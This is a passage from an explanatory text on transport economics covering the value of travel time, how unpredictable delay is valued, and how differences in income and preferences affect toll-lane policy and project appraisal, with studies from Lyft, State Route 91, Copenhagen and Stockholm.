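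Fayyaz and colleagues got that control with a driving simulator. Their 74 participants, also in Sydney, made five choices between a toll motorway and a free urban road, once in an online survey and once in the simulator. The motorway always took six minutes and cost one, two or three Australian dollars. The urban road took between four and twelve minutes. In the simulator, participants started with A$60 and watched a researcher take coins from their jar when they chose the motorway. If they chose the urban road, they drew a card that determined how long the trip would take, and then had to drive it. Those with shorter drives could go home sooner.

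Participants chose the motorway 36% of the time in the survey but only 26% of the time in the simulator. By that measure, the survey exaggerated people's willingness to pay, which is the opposite of the Californian result. Yet the estimated value of time was higher in the simulator, although the difference was not statistically significant. Both can be true because the statistical model separates people's dislike of using the toll road at any price from their dislike of paying each extra dollar. In the simulator, people had a stronger dislike of the toll road itself but a weaker dislike of each extra dollar, and only the latter affects the value of time.

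The whole ten-point drop in use matters for forecasting traffic on a new toll road, but estimating the value of time requires separating the drop into its parts. That was difficult here because the motorway was never free, and Fayyaz and colleagues recommend including a toll of zero in future experiments. They also acknowledge that nobody in a simulator can be late for work, which removes one of the main reasons for paying a real toll.

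The order of the tasks also mattered. People who took the survey first chose the motorway 34% of the time in the survey and 22% in the simulator. The gap was smaller for those who started in the simulator, who chose it 39% of the time in the survey and 33% in the simulator. Experiencing the consequences first may have helped them answer the survey more realistically. Fayyaz and colleagues therefore suggest giving people a few simulator trials and then a longer survey, which would cost less than using the simulator throughout.

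Another option is to fit one statistical model to both kinds of data. In the survey choices, time, cost and reliability vary separately, while the real choices show what people do when they have to pay. The model must allow one kind of choice to be more random than the other. The analyst must also decide whether both kinds of data share the same value of time. Assuming that they do produces a single value between the two and hides the disagreement. Small, Winston and Yan let the coefficients for cost, time and reliability differ between the two kinds of data. Their pooled model produced the $20 and $9 for State Route 91, so pooling made the gap easier to measure but did not remove it.

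### The Lyft experiments

Two experiments at Lyft, an American company whose app connects passengers with drivers, combined the advantages of both methods. *The Value of Time in the United States* (Goldszmidt, List and colleagues, 2020) reports that the company randomly changed the waits people saw when they opened the app, and in one experiment the prices too. The passengers' choices had real consequences, and the researchers knew exactly what Lyft had shown them. The data cover 14.8 million sessions by 3.7 million customers in 13 cities. A session begins when someone opens the app and ends when they take a ride or do nothing for half an hour.

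The first experiment ran for eight weeks in December 2015 and January 2016, with 720,059 customers in nine cities. Lyft randomly assigned each customer to one of six groups, which combined a normal or longer wait with a low, normal or high price. It lengthened waits by withholding the nearest drivers, which added 1.6 minutes on average, or about 50%. It changed prices by adjusting the surcharge it adds when demand is high. Completed rides cost about 2.5% more than normal in the high-price groups and 2% less in the low-price groups.

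The researchers then measured how often people requested a ride. A 10% higher price reduced requests by about 5.9%, while a 10% longer wait reduced them by only about 0.43%. A 10% longer wait therefore put people off as much as a price rise of about 0.72%. At the average price of $13.83 and the average wait of 3.08 minutes, 18.5 seconds of waiting was equivalent to ten cents. As a formula:

value of time = (0.0427 / 0.5942) × ($13.83 / 3.08 minutes) = $0.32 a minute

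The unrounded estimate is $19.38 an hour in 2015 dollars, with a standard error of $1.39. That is about 75% of the average after-tax wage and roughly equal to the median. Goldszmidt and colleagues calculate that federal guidance at the time implied at most $14.20 an hour, and they conclude that the United States undervalues projects that save time.

The value of time was above $24 an hour in the weekday rush hours, about 50% higher than at other times. It averaged nearly $20 on weekdays and around $18 at weekends, but this difference was not consistently significant. It was about 20% higher in city centres than in suburbs, and it was $26.56 in snow compared with $19.04 in dry weather. Cities with higher wages tended to have higher values, although the differences between cities could have been due to chance.

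However, Lyft did not randomise who travelled in snow or in city centres, so other differences between the passengers may explain part of these results. For example, business users were less sensitive to price than other customers, presumably because many could pass the cost on to an employer.

The second experiment, from April to June 2017, involved 3.3 million passengers and 9.7 million sessions. Lyft randomised by place and hour instead of by customer, and added at least 60, 150 or 240 seconds to the wait. It did not randomise prices, so the experiment measures how sensitive passengers are to waiting but cannot give a new value of time. Across the whole sample, a 10% longer wait again reduced requests by about 0.43%. Passengers were again more sensitive on weekdays, at rush hour and in the rain.

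The difference between city centres and other areas was reversed, with passengers outside the centre responding more strongly to a longer wait. This may be partly because their waits were already longer, since in the experiment sensitivity increased with the length of the wait. When the normal wait was one minute, a 1% increase reduced requests by between 0.005% and 0.018%, depending on how much time Lyft added. When it was ten minutes, a 1% increase reduced them by between 0.23% and 0.29%. 1% of ten minutes is ten times as long as 1% of one minute, but the response was more than ten times as large, so an extra second put people off more when the wait was already long.

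### What the Lyft experiments leave open

The experiments included no hypothetical questions, so they cannot show whether a survey of the same passengers would have given a lower value. They also cover only people who had opened the app. If people open it mainly when they are in a hurry, $19.38 is too high for everyday life. Goldszmidt and colleagues checked for this by comparing frequent users, who presumably use Lyft for ordinary trips too, with everyone else. The most frequent users valued time about 20% less, but the difference was not statistically significant. Reweighting the sample to resemble the American population made little difference to the estimate.

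Applying the estimate to time spent riding in a car is a bigger leap. Lyft changed waits by a few minutes, and many passengers could spend them indoors or answering messages. The researchers assume that a minute of this waiting is worth as much as a minute of travel, which they say no experiment has tested. They think their figure may be a lower bound for less comfortable situations, such as a traffic jam. But transport analysts usually put a higher value on saving a minute of waiting than a minute of riding, which would make the figure too high for time in a moving car. The experiments also cannot show what people would pay to save an hour or more.

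Even here, the researchers could not be sure what people had in mind when they chose. Passengers in the first experiment could request a ride without entering a destination, and saw an estimate of the basic fare in only about a third of sessions. In the rest, they saw the surcharge as a percentage and had to guess the dollar amount.

Lyft also had a commercial interest in the subject, and three of the six authors worked there as data scientists, according to UChicago News' *For Lyft users, time is money*. The company has since introduced a discount for passengers who are willing to wait longer, according to *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time* (Buchholz, Doval and colleagues, 2025). That paper provides a later comparison from Prague, where nearby taxi drivers on the Liftago app bid for each trip and the passenger chooses among offers with different prices and waits. From 1.9 million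 requests and 5.2 million bids, Buchholz and colleagues estimated an average value of time of $13.21 an hour, with large differences between passengers.

The prices and waits in the Prague study came from drivers' bids and locations instead of random assignment, so it does not replicate the Lyft experiment. Incomes and alternative transport also differ between Prague and American cities. Castillo's study of Uber in Houston, which Goldszmidt and colleagues discuss, estimated the value of time at about $2 a minute, or $120 an hour. That is six times the Lyft figure, although both studies observed Americans making real choices in a ride-hailing app. Castillo had no experiment, and inferred people's response to price partly from the way Uber rounded its surcharges. The Houston and Lyft estimates differ by more than the estimates from surveys and real choices in California.

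## How is unpredictable delay valued?

Economists value unpredictable delay by estimating what people would pay to make a travel or waiting time less variable without changing its average. A value of time, such as the $19.38 an hour from the Lyft experiment, measures only what people would pay for a shorter average. Using it alone, two services with the same average time would be valued equally, even if one is much better for its users.

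Suppose two AI services can write a report from a set of files. The steady service always takes 10 minutes. The erratic one takes 8 minutes nine times out of ten and 28 minutes otherwise, which also averages 10. Someone who needs the report for a meeting can start the steady service 10 minutes beforehand. With the erratic service, she must start 28 minutes beforehand to be certain of having the report, and it will usually be ready 20 minutes early. If she starts later, she will sometimes go into the meeting without it.

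Only delay that people cannot foresee makes a trip unreliable. Carrion and Levinson (2012), in *Value of travel time reliability*, distinguish it from predictable variation such as rush-hour traffic. If a drive takes 20 minutes at noon and always takes 35 minutes at eight in the morning, a commuter can leave earlier and still arrive on time. Her morning trip is 15 minutes longer but still reliable. An analyst who pooled all the trips in a day would mistake that difference for unreliability.

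### Two models of unreliability

The mean-variance model puts a price directly on variability. It comes from finance, where investors weigh an expected return against its risk, and Jackson and Jucker applied it to transport in 1982. Despite its name, analysts usually measure variability by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical trip time is from the average. For the erratic AI service, it is 6 minutes. The cost of a trip is then:

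cost = a × average time + b × standard deviation

Researchers estimate the weights a and b from people's choices, just as they estimate the weights on time and money. The reliability ratio is b/a. If it is 0.7, taking 10 minutes off the standard deviation is worth as much as taking 7 minutes off the average. The model does not explain why people dislike variability, and it treats a trip that is quicker than expected as just as bad as one that is slower by the same amount.

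The scheduling model starts from what variability does to people's plans. William Vickrey proposed it in 1969, and Kenneth Small estimated a version in 1982 from the arrival times of commuters in the San Francisco Bay Area. The traveller has a preferred arrival time, such as the start of work, and three costs:

cost = α × minutes of travel + β × minutes early + γ × minutes late

Here α is the cost of a minute of travel, β the cost of arriving a minute early and γ the cost of arriving a minute late. A traveller who arrives early loses time they could have spent at home. For the Bay Area commuters, in round numbers, a minute early cost half as much as a minute of travel and a minute late cost twice as much, so β = 0.5α and γ = 2α.

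### How the two models connect

*The value of reliability* (Fosgerau and Karlström, 2010) proved that the scheduling model leads to the mean-variance formula if travellers choose the best time to leave. The proof assumes that travellers know how likely each travel time is, and that these probabilities do not depend on when they leave.

Suppose she considers leaving one minute earlier. On days when she would have been late, this saves her γ. On all other days, it costs her β, because she arrives another minute early. If p is her chance of being late, she has found the best departure time when the two effects balance:

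p × γ = (1 − p) × β, which gives p = β/(β + γ)

With β = 0.5α and γ = 2α, p is 0.5/2.5, or 20%. This does not depend on how variable the trip is. If the road becomes less reliable, she leaves earlier and is late just as often as before, so counting her late arrivals would not reveal that she is worse off.

The next step is to write the travel time as μ + σX, where μ is the average, σ is the standard deviation and X describes the shape of the distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. To be late 20% of the time, she must allow μ + zσ minutes, where z is the value that X exceeds 20% of the time. For a normal distribution, the familiar symmetric bell curve, z is 0.84. On any given day, she is then late by σ(X − z) minutes or early by σ(z − X) minutes. Both are proportional to σ, so doubling the standard deviation doubles her average earliness and her average lateness.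 Her expected cost is therefore linear in the average and the standard deviation:

expected cost = αμ + (β + γ)Hσ

Fosgerau and Karlström call H the mean lateness factor. It equals the chance of being late multiplied by how far the late trips are above the average, measured in standard deviations. In a normal distribution, the slowest fifth of trips are 1.4 standard deviations above the average, so H is 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.28. The reliability ratio is the weight on σ divided by the weight on μ:

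(β + γ)H/α = 2.5 × 0.28 = 0.7

Because (β + γ) × p equals β, the same result also has a simpler form:

expected cost = α × average time + β × (average of the late trips − average time)

Suppose a commuter would pay 40 cents to avoid a minute of travel, 20 cents to avoid arriving a minute early and 80 cents to avoid arriving a minute late. Her drive times are normally distributed, with a mean of 30 minutes and a standard deviation of 10. She minimizes her expected cost by allowing 38.4 minutes, which makes her late on the slowest fifth of her trips. Those trips take 44 minutes on average, 14 more than her overall average. The driving costs her an average of $12.00 per trip, and the unreliability adds 20 cents × 14 = $2.80.

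Of that $2.80 cost of unreliability, $1.91 (about two thirds) comes from days when she arrives early and $0.89 from days when she arrives late. Halving the standard deviation would be worth $1.40 a trip to her, as much as shortening the average drive by three and a half minutes.

### Costlier lateness and longer tails

If being late costs more, travellers accept a smaller chance of it, and their costs depend on a more extreme part of the distribution. Fosgerau and Karlström calculated H for a normal distribution and for actual travel times on an 11-kilometre stretch of a busy road into Copenhagen. Their data, from matched number plates, covered 24,271 minutes of weekday traffic in early 2007. The Copenhagen times had a heavy tail, meaning that very slow trips were more common than in a normal distribution. With β kept at 0.5α, their figures imply these reliability ratios:

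| Accepted chance of being late | Cost of a late minute, as a multiple of α | Ratio, normal distribution | Ratio, Copenhagen road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 0.87 | 1.07 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 1.03 | 1.42 |

The shape of the distribution hardly matters to someone who accepts a 20% chance of being late. Small calculates a ratio of 0.69 even if every time within a range is equally likely. For someone who accepts only a 5% chance, however, the heavy tail raises the ratio by more than a third. It lowers the ratio for someone who minds being early and late equally, and so is late half the time. A few very slow trips account for much of the standard deviation in Copenhagen, so most other trips are closer to the average than a normal distribution with the same standard deviation would suggest.

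The reliability ratio therefore depends on the road as well as on people's preferences. Fosgerau and Karlström warn that analysts cannot simply take a value of reliability from one setting and use it in another. They mention a cost-benefit analysis of Stockholm's congestion charge that did this with estimates from an earlier survey.

The average and standard deviation of travel time change with the time of departure because of rush hour. Fosgerau and Karlström estimate that ignoring this overstates the value of reliability on the Copenhagen road by only about 1%. Unreliability made up about 15% of the total time cost there.

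The formula does not hold for a bus or train with a fixed timetable, because passengers cannot choose exactly when they leave. *The value of travel time variance* (Fosgerau and Engelson, 2011) derives a result that does cover timetables. Its model has no sharp deadline. As the morning goes on, time at home gradually becomes less valuable and time at work more valuable. The cost of unreliability is then proportional to the variance (the square of the standard deviation), whatever the shape of the travel time distribution, so doubling the standard deviation quadruples the cost instead of doubling it.

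### Is there more to unreliability than being early or late?

The scheduling model assumes that people do not mind uncertainty itself. *Valuations of travel time variability in scheduling versus mean-variance models* (Börjesson, Eliasson and Franklin, 2012) tested this with 1,260 metro and commuter-train passengers in Stockholm. In one set of questions, passengers chose between trips with known departure and arrival times, which revealed their values of α, β and γ. In the other set, they chose between trips with different risks of delay, such as a 45-minute delay once every two months.

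The two sets of answers gave similar values for ordinary travel time, €6.70 and €6.00 an hour, but very different values for delay. When a delay happens on only one trip in 40, the scheduling model implies that leaving earlier is not worthwhile, so delay should cost α + γ, or €10.90 an hour. The passengers' answers about risk implied €45.10, more than four times as much. In the model without a sharp deadline, the gap was nine- or tenfold.

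Börjesson and colleagues suggest that an unexpected delay is worse than a late arrival known in advance. A passenger who knows beforehand that she will arrive 20 minutes late can move her meeting, but one who finds out on the train cannot. Uncertainty can also make people anxious or force them to prepare a backup plan. The survey may also have exaggerated how much delays bother passengers, because the questions drew attention to delays or because passengers hoped to push the operator into reducing them.

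In other studies, the costs of being early or late explain more of the value of avoiding delay, which leaves less to attribute to anxiety and planning. Small cites a meta-analysis by Tseng in which adding these costs to a model reduced the separate effect of unreliability by about 80%. In Stockholm, they explained only about a quarter of the value of avoiding delay. The difference may arise because many surveys show several possible arrival times for each trip, so the estimated cost of being late already includes the cost of being surprised, while passengers in Stockholm knew exactly how late they would be.

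### Estimates and why they vary

Carrion and Levinson collected 68 estimates of the reliability ratio from 17 studies. The study averages ranged from 0.10 to 2.51, and individual estimates from 0.08 to 3.29. At the lowest estimate, cutting the standard deviation of travel time by 10 minutes is worth less than cutting the average by one minute, while at the highest, it is worth as much as cutting the average by 33 minutes. Small reports that most estimates for car travel are between 0.8 and 1.3, with somewhat higher values for public transport.

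Carrion and Levinson tried to explain the spread using features such as the region, the time of day and whether the choices were real or hypothetical. The only clear result was that Californian studies had higher ratios, and they called the analysis inconclusive. The spread is hard to explain partly because researchers measure unreliability in different ways. Some use the standard deviation, while others use the gap between the median and a high percentile, such as the 90th (the time within which 90% of trips finish). Carrion and Levinson had to assume that travel times follow a normal distribution to convert between these measures.

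Travellers experience individual delays but never see their distribution. If a long delay occurs once in 100 trips, someone who has made the trip 50 times has a 61% chance of never having experienced one. She may still worry about it because a colleague was caught in one, or she may not consider it at all. Analysts who study real choices have to guess what delays people expected, as in San Diego, and they rarely know when each person wanted to arrive.

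In surveys, researchers can state the risks outright, but they have to present them in a way people understand. They have tried histograms, bars marked with departure and arrival times, and boxes arranged like a clock face. Carrion and Levinson favour a plain list of five equally likely arrival times, which people found easiest to follow when Tseng and colleagues compared several formats in face-to-face interviews. Tseng and colleagues advised against the bars, which Hollander had used in the study with the lowest average ratio, 0.10. But the display cannot explain all the disagreement, because studies that used similar lists produced average ratios of 0.55, 0.98 and 2.51.

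The estimated value of avoiding delay also depends on which answers researchers keep. Some Stockholm passengers said they would cancel the trip when the risk of delay was high. Including those answers nearly doubled the estimate, but Börjesson and colleagues left them out because the resulting models were inconsistent.

*Value of time multipliers for walk time, wait time, service headway* (Wardman, Murphy and Ojeda-Cabral, 2026) is the largest review so far, covering 606 studies from 52 countries. It includes ratios for reliability and others, such as the value of waiting relative to riding. Where real and hypothetical choices gave different ratios, those from real choices were almost always higher. The review also favours reducing the traditional factor of two for walking and waiting to 1.75 or 1.5.

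### How official methods treat reliability

British passenger railways widely use a simpler measure, average lateness. The method, as Carrion and Levinson describe it, puts one weight on scheduled journey time and another on average minutes late at the destination, counting early trains as zero. Adding slack to the timetable reduces lateness but lengthens the scheduled journey, and the formula includes both effects.

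The Netherlands left reliability out of its official cost-benefit analyses until experts agreed on provisional values. It then adopted the standard deviation as its measure, which was convenient for traffic modelling, according to the Technical University of Denmark's *The valuation of travel time variability* (2015). The presentation notes that variances can be added along a route if delays on different stretches are independent, but standard deviations cannot. Two such stretches with standard deviations of 3 and 4 minutes have a combined standard deviation of 5 minutes, not 7. The Dutch approach also excluded extreme events, which travellers care about but make the statistics noisier.

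*The Valuation of Travel Time Variability*, a working paper published by the OECD, recommends treating survey values with scepticism and making more use of large datasets of real choices. It still argues that governments should include the best available value of reliability, because leaving it out values it at zero and favours projects that do nothing to improve it. Wardman and colleagues conclude that official reliability ratios need refining, although their results support the official weights on late time.

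### Which statistic matters for a computing service

Computing services also have variable completion times, and Fosgerau and Karlström note that deciding when to join a queue is the same kind of problem as deciding when to leave home. The right statistic for a service's delay depends on the user's deadline and whether she can plan around the delay.

If every minute of waiting is equally bad and the user has no deadline, only the average wait matters, so the steady and erratic AI services are equally good. Someone who runs a long series of jobs one after another is roughly in this situation, because fast and slow runs tend to cancel out.

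If she has a deadline but can choose when to start, she can use the rule for travellers. If a minute late is four times as bad for her as a minute early, she accepts a 20% chance of being late. She can therefore ignore the erratic service's 10% risk of delay and start it 8 minutes before her meeting. If a late minute is 19 times as bad, she accepts only a 5% chance and must start 28 minutes before. She therefore needs to know the service's median time (8 minutes) in the first case and its 95th percentile (28 minutes) in the second.

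She can use a percentile to decide when to start, but it does not measure the whole cost of unreliability, which depends on the average of all the times beyond it. Two services could both finish 95% of jobs within 10 minutes, while the remaining jobs take 15 minutes on one and three hours on the other. *On the value of distribution tail in the valuation of travel time* (Zang, Batley and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar criticism of percentiles in transport. It cites a study of busy Dutch motorways in which the unluckiest 5% of drivers had almost five times as much delay as the unluckiest 50%. In the paper's numerical examples, delay beyond the traveller's safety margin can account for more than 10% of the cost of a trip. Fosgerau and Karlström's formula already includes this delay, so adding it separately would count it twice.

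Some deadlines are absolute, as when a website stops accepting applications at midnight. Then the chance of finishing in time is what matters, and the less reliable service can be the better one. The erratic service finishes in time nine times out of ten, whether the user has 20 minutes left or nine. The steady service always finishes within 20 minutes but never within nine, so the erratic one is better for a user with nine minutes left. Small makes a related point about travellers going to the airport, who seem to value their time very highly but are really worried about missing their flight.

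A user who needs an answer as soon as she thinks of the question cannot build in a safety margin by starting early. Rare delays also become common when a task has many steps. If each step has a 1% chance of being slow, independently of the others, the chance of at least one slow step is 18% for a task with 20 steps and 63% for a task with 100. A company that looks only at the 95th percentile of individual steps could miss delays that affect most of its users.

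Early warning can help even when the service gets no faster. If the erratic service could warn the user after a few seconds that a job would take 28 minutes, she could postpone her meeting or prepare without the report. The average, the standard deviation and every percentile in the company's logs would stay the same.

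## Whose minute counts for how much?

People differ widely in how much they would pay to save a minute, depending on their income, their tastes, and how much of a hurry they are in that day. An analyst who uses one average for everyone can misjudge any policy that lets people choose, such as a toll lane beside a free one. Differences in income also raise the moral question of whether a minute should count for more in public decisions because the person who saves it can pay more.

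### Estimating a spread

The simple logit model gives every driver the same weights on time and money, while the mixed logit model lets the weights vary from person to person. The analyst assumes that the weights follow some distribution across the population, often a bell curve, and estimates its average and width rather than each person's weights. To predict how many people will pay a toll, a computer draws many sets of weights from the distribution, applies the simple logit formula to each, and averages the results.

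In the earlier toll-road example, every driver valued time at $20 an hour, and 54% of them paid $4 to save 15 minutes. Suppose instead that half the drivers value time at $8 an hour and half at $32, with the same weight on cost as before. The formula predicts that 43% of the first group and 65% of the second will pay, which again averages 54%. Counting the cars on the toll road would not reveal that the drivers differ, but tracking each driver's choices over several trips would. If everyone faced the same choice eight times, 1.6% of the mixed population would pay every time, compared with 0.7% if all drivers were alike. Mixed logit uses patterns like this to separate lasting differences between people from chance variation in their choices.

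### Drivers on State Route 91

*Uncovering the Distribution of Motorists' Preferences for Travel Time and Reliability* (Small, Winston and Yan, 2005) applied this model to State Route 91, the Californian road with tolled express lanes beside free ones. The survey gave each respondent up to eight hypothetical choices. In one, the free lanes took 25 minutes, with an unexpected delay of 10 minutes or more one day in 5. The express lanes took 15 minutes and cost $3.75, with such a delay one day in 20. Students also drove the free lanes repeatedly on 11 days to measure the conditions people faced when making real choices. The researchers defined unreliability as the gap between the median travel time and the 80th percentile, a measure that ignores unusually fast days.

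They used real choices to estimate a median value of time of $21.46 an hour, about 93% of the average wage, and a median value of reliability of $19.56 an hour. The survey answers again gave a lower value of time, $11.92 an hour. (Brownstone and Small's somewhat different figures came from the same project.) Between five and nine in the morning, the express lanes typically saved 3.3 minutes and removed 1.6 minutes of unreliability. Those improvements were worth $1.18 and $0.52 at the median values, so reliability made up about a third of the lanes' appeal.

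The values varied widely between drivers. Across the middle half of drivers, they spanned $10.47 an hour for time, about half the median, and $26.49 for reliability, more than the median. For time, measured characteristics such as income and trip distance would alone produce a range of only $4.04, while unmeasured differences would produce $7.12.

Income still had a strong effect among high earners. An extra dollar of toll lowered utility by 1.87 units for drivers with household incomes below $60,000, but by only 0.67 units for those above $100,000. An extra minute lowered it by about 0.69 units at the median trip distance. Dividing the effect of a minute by the effect of a dollar, and converting to hours, gives about $22 an hour for the first group and $62 for the second. In this model, richer drivers dislike a minute of traffic as much as the others do, but a dollar of toll bothers them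 less. The equal dislike of traffic is an assumption, because the researchers let income affect only the weight on cost.

The spread is also less certain than the medians. Small and colleagues could not estimate the unmeasured differences from real choices alone, so they assumed that the weight on time varied as much in real choices as in survey answers. When they later used nearly the same data to model carpooling and the purchase of an electronic toll tag as well, the median value of time hardly changed, but the range for the middle half of drivers widened from $10.47 to $19.02.

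### When users can sort themselves

Suppose a busy road has six free lanes and every trip takes 20 minutes. Half the drivers are hurried and would pay $1 to save a minute, while the other half are patient and would pay 20 cents. The road authority puts a $5 toll on four of the lanes. Trips in the tolled lanes fall to 12 minutes, and trips in the two free lanes rise to 30. Taking a tolled lane now saves 18 minutes, which is worth $18 to a hurried driver and $3.60 to a patient one, so only the hurried drivers pay the toll.

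The average trip now takes 21 minutes, a minute longer than before. Each hurried driver saves eight minutes, worth $8, and each patient driver loses ten minutes, worth $2. That is a gain of $6 for every pair of drivers, or $3 each, before anyone pays the toll. Valuing the extra minute at the average of 60 cents would wrongly show a loss of 60 cents per driver, because the people who gained time were the ones who valued it most.

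Whether everyone benefits depends on how the toll revenue is used. After paying $5, a hurried driver is $3 better off, while a patient driver is $2 worse off. If the authority shares the revenue equally, each driver receives $2.50, which leaves the hurried driver $5.50 better off and the patient driver 50 cents better off. If it spends the money on something patient drivers do not care about, the patient driver is still $2 worse off. The same arithmetic applies when an AI company gives paying users priority on a fixed number of computers, which slows the service for everyone else.

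In 2001, Small and Yan used a model with two groups of drivers to show that such differences can change the case for toll lanes. With a spread like the $10.47 on State Route 91, the greatest possible benefit from tolling only some lanes is about four times what it would be if all drivers were alike.

*Differentiated Road Pricing, Express Lanes, and Carpools* (Small, Winston and Yan, 2006) simulates several policies on a ten-mile road like State Route 91, with two express lanes and four ordinary ones. It assumes heavier traffic than the real road had, so that a trip with no tolls takes 20 minutes, compared with eight on an empty road. The table gives the results per potential traveller per trip, relative to no tolls. Lower-income travellers are those with household incomes below $60,000.

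| Policy | Toll, express / ordinary lanes | Median lower-income traveller | Median higher-income traveller | Toll revenue | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express lanes for carpools only | none | +$0.64 | +$1.68 | $0 | $2.11 |
| Carpools free, others pay for express lanes | $9.23 / $0 | +$0.51 | +$1.61 | $0.24 | $2.25 |
| Everyone pays for express lanes | $8.69 / $0 | −$0.37 | +$1.27 | $1.64 | $2.14 |
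| Everyone pays in all lanes | $10.14 / $8.16 | −$3.20 | +$0.92 | $5.35 | $2.99 |
| All lanes tolled, carpools free | $6.33 / $5.34 | +$0.11 | +$4.48 | $1.81 | $2.79 |
| Same, with limited losses | $9.65 / $1.90 | +$0.08 | +$2.47 | $1.05 | $2.41 |

Charging everyone in every lane produces the largest total gain, but about three quarters of travellers gain nothing or lose before the government spends the revenue. As a compromise, the researchers designed the last policy to produce the largest total gain possible while ensuring that the traveller a quarter of the way up from the worst-off loses no more than 98 cents. That traveller loses the same amount when everyone pays for the express lanes only, and drivers in California and Toronto had tolerated similar arrangements.

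If all travellers had the same preferences, letting solo drivers pay to use the carpool lanes would achieve almost nothing, because nobody would be in enough of a hurry to benefit from separate lanes. The results also depend on Los Angeles's unusually high rate of carpooling. With about half as many carpools, reserving lanes for them produced a loss of 50 cents per traveller. The simulated population consists of copies of just 79 survey respondents, about 13 of whom had higher incomes, so the figures for higher-income travellers are especially uncertain.

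Critics call express lanes "Lexus lanes", and *Credit-Based vs. Discount-Based Congestion Pricing* (2026) summarises their complaint that the wealthiest drivers get a faster trip while poorer ones stay in slower lanes. Cook and Li (2024) tested this in *Value Pricing or Lexus Lanes?* with toll records from Interstate 405 near Seattle. They found that the existing tolls produced a net gain of $8,500 each morning compared with making the same number of lanes free for everyone. Drivers in all four income quarters gained, and the poorest quarter gained the most, about $5,000.

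The main reason was where people live. Poorer drivers tended to travel farther on the highway, and the toll rose more slowly with distance than the time saved. Drivers also benefited from the option of using the express lanes, even on days when they did not use them. Someone who rarely pays the toll can still leave home later, because she can buy a faster trip if traffic is bad. Cook and Li attribute $6,900 of the daily gain to this option. But the overall gain assumes that the government returns all the toll revenue, $37,600 a day. Without that, drivers as a whole lose $29,100.

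The Seattle drivers' values of time also seemed much more alike than those of drivers on State Route 91. They averaged $20.40 an hour, and 90% fell between $17.16 and $22.59. Part of the contrast may come from the data, since Cook and Li judged income by the driver's neighbourhood and the price of her car, which can hide differences between neighbours.

### Different people or different days?

About a quarter of the surveyed drivers on State Route 91 used the express lanes. If the same drivers paid every day, the benefits went to a fixed group. But if every driver paid one day in four, they all got a faster trip when they most needed it, and the nickname "Lexus lanes" is a poor description.

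One of the surveys recorded a week of trips, and 87% of respondents made the same choice every day. This suggests lasting differences between people, but habit or the need to open an account before using the lanes could produce the same pattern. The model cannot distinguish between these explanations because it gives each person one fixed value of time.

Mackie and colleagues point out that the same traveller's value of time can also change with the hour and the kind of trip, and that this is easy to confuse with differences in income. The higher rush-hour values in the Lyft experiment could reflect more urgent trips or richer passengers.

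Researchers have studied income more than any other difference between people. They usually express its effect as an elasticity, the percentage by which the value of time rises when income rises by 1%. Binsuwadan, Wardman and colleagues (2023) collected 268 estimates from 49 studies in *The income elasticity of the value of travel time savings*. The mean was 0.34 and the median 0.23. At the mean, someone with twice the income would pay only about 27% more to save a minute. Even this may be too high, because the researchers left out 12 negative estimates.

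As in the British evidence, estimates that follow a country over time are higher, averaging 0.55, compared with 0.32 for the rest. This matters because a new road will save time for decades, during which incomes will probably rise. Binsuwadan and colleagues conclude that their results support the common official practice of raising the value of time in line with income, an elasticity of one. The support is modest, because only 22 of the estimates measured change over time, and for car trips at typical incomes they predict elasticities between 0.59 and 0.89. In making those predictions, they also assume that the higher estimates in journal articles are the most reliable.

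Other influences on the value of time change along with income. Börjesson, Kouwenhoven and de Jong (2023), in *Can repeated surveys reveal the variation of the value of travel time*, compared national surveys taken 13 or 14 years apart in the Netherlands and Sweden. Among people with the same income, the value of time had mostly fallen. Binsuwadan and colleagues suggest that phones and laptops have made travel time more useful, which would reduce the benefit of a faster trip. The effect of income may also differ between income levels. Small cites a study that found an elasticity near zero at low incomes and well above one at high incomes, whereas in the meta-analysis it fell slightly as incomes rose.

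### Should a richer person's minute count for more?

Suppose a government can speed up the trains in one of two towns. Either project would save 1,000 passengers ten minutes a day. In the richer town, people would pay $30 to save an hour, so ten minutes is worth $5 to each passenger. In the poorer town, they would pay $12, so ten minutes is worth $2. If the government values the time by what passengers would pay for it, the benefits are $5,000 a day in the richer town and $2,000 in the poorer one, and the richer town gets the faster trains.

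Mackie and colleagues express the problem as a formula. When a group of people save some time, the gain in social welfare is approximately:

Ω × λ × v × minutes saved

Here v is what a person would pay to save a minute, λ is the utility that a dollar gives them, and Ω is the weight that society puts on their utility. Multiplying λ by v gives the utility of a minute. An analyst who uses v alone is in effect setting Ω equal to 1/λ. λ is usually lower for rich people, so this choice gives their utility more weight. Mackie and colleagues call the assumption highly regressive.

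The economist Robert Sugden, whom they cite as an opponent, argued for using willingness to pay without adjustment. The best argument for this is that it respects the trade-offs people make for themselves. If the poorer town's passengers would rather have $3 each than save ten minutes, a government that wants to help them should give them the $3. On this view, transport planners should look for the largest total gain and leave redistribution to taxes and benefits. The argument is most convincing when users pay for the improvement, and weaker when everyone's taxes pay for it and nobody compensates the town that goes without.

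A single standard value, sometimes called an equity value, counts everyone's minutes equally. At the average of $21 an hour, ten minutes is worth $3.50 in either town, so the two projects tie. British appraisal has long used standard values for travel outside work, which Mackie and colleagues interpret as an attempt to correct the bias towards the rich. A standard value is also simple, and it prevents a wealthy district from attracting more public investment just by being wealthy.

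But a standard value can harm the people it is meant to protect. Suppose the faster trains come with a $3 fare increase. Using the standard value, an analyst calculates a net benefit of 50 cents per passenger in both towns. But passengers in the poorer town pay $3 more for a time saving worth $2 to them, so each is a dollar worse off. This happens because the analyst has adjusted the value of time but not the value of money. Mackie and colleagues acknowledge this inconsistency and say only practical reasons can justify it.

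A standard value also ignores why people's values differ. It multiplies the poorer passengers' willingness to pay by 1.75 and the richer passengers' by 0.7. It would do the same if both towns had equal incomes and the second town's passengers valued speed less because they had comfortable seats. Rizzi and Steimetz, in *On Using Standard Values of Time in Project Appraisal*, spell out the social weights behind standard values and contrast equity between incomes with equity between preferences. Evening out differences in income may be fair, but it is harder to see why a shorter journey should count as much for someone who enjoys the ride as for someone who has to stand.

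In *Should values of time be differentiated?*, Börjesson and Eliasson (2017) make a similar distinction. They derive a rule for a government that gives all income groups equal weight and finds it costly to redistribute money. For taxpayer-funded projects, the rule lets the value of time vary with how much utility people get from saving it, so a minute saved on a crowded train would be valued more highly than a minute saved on a quiet one.

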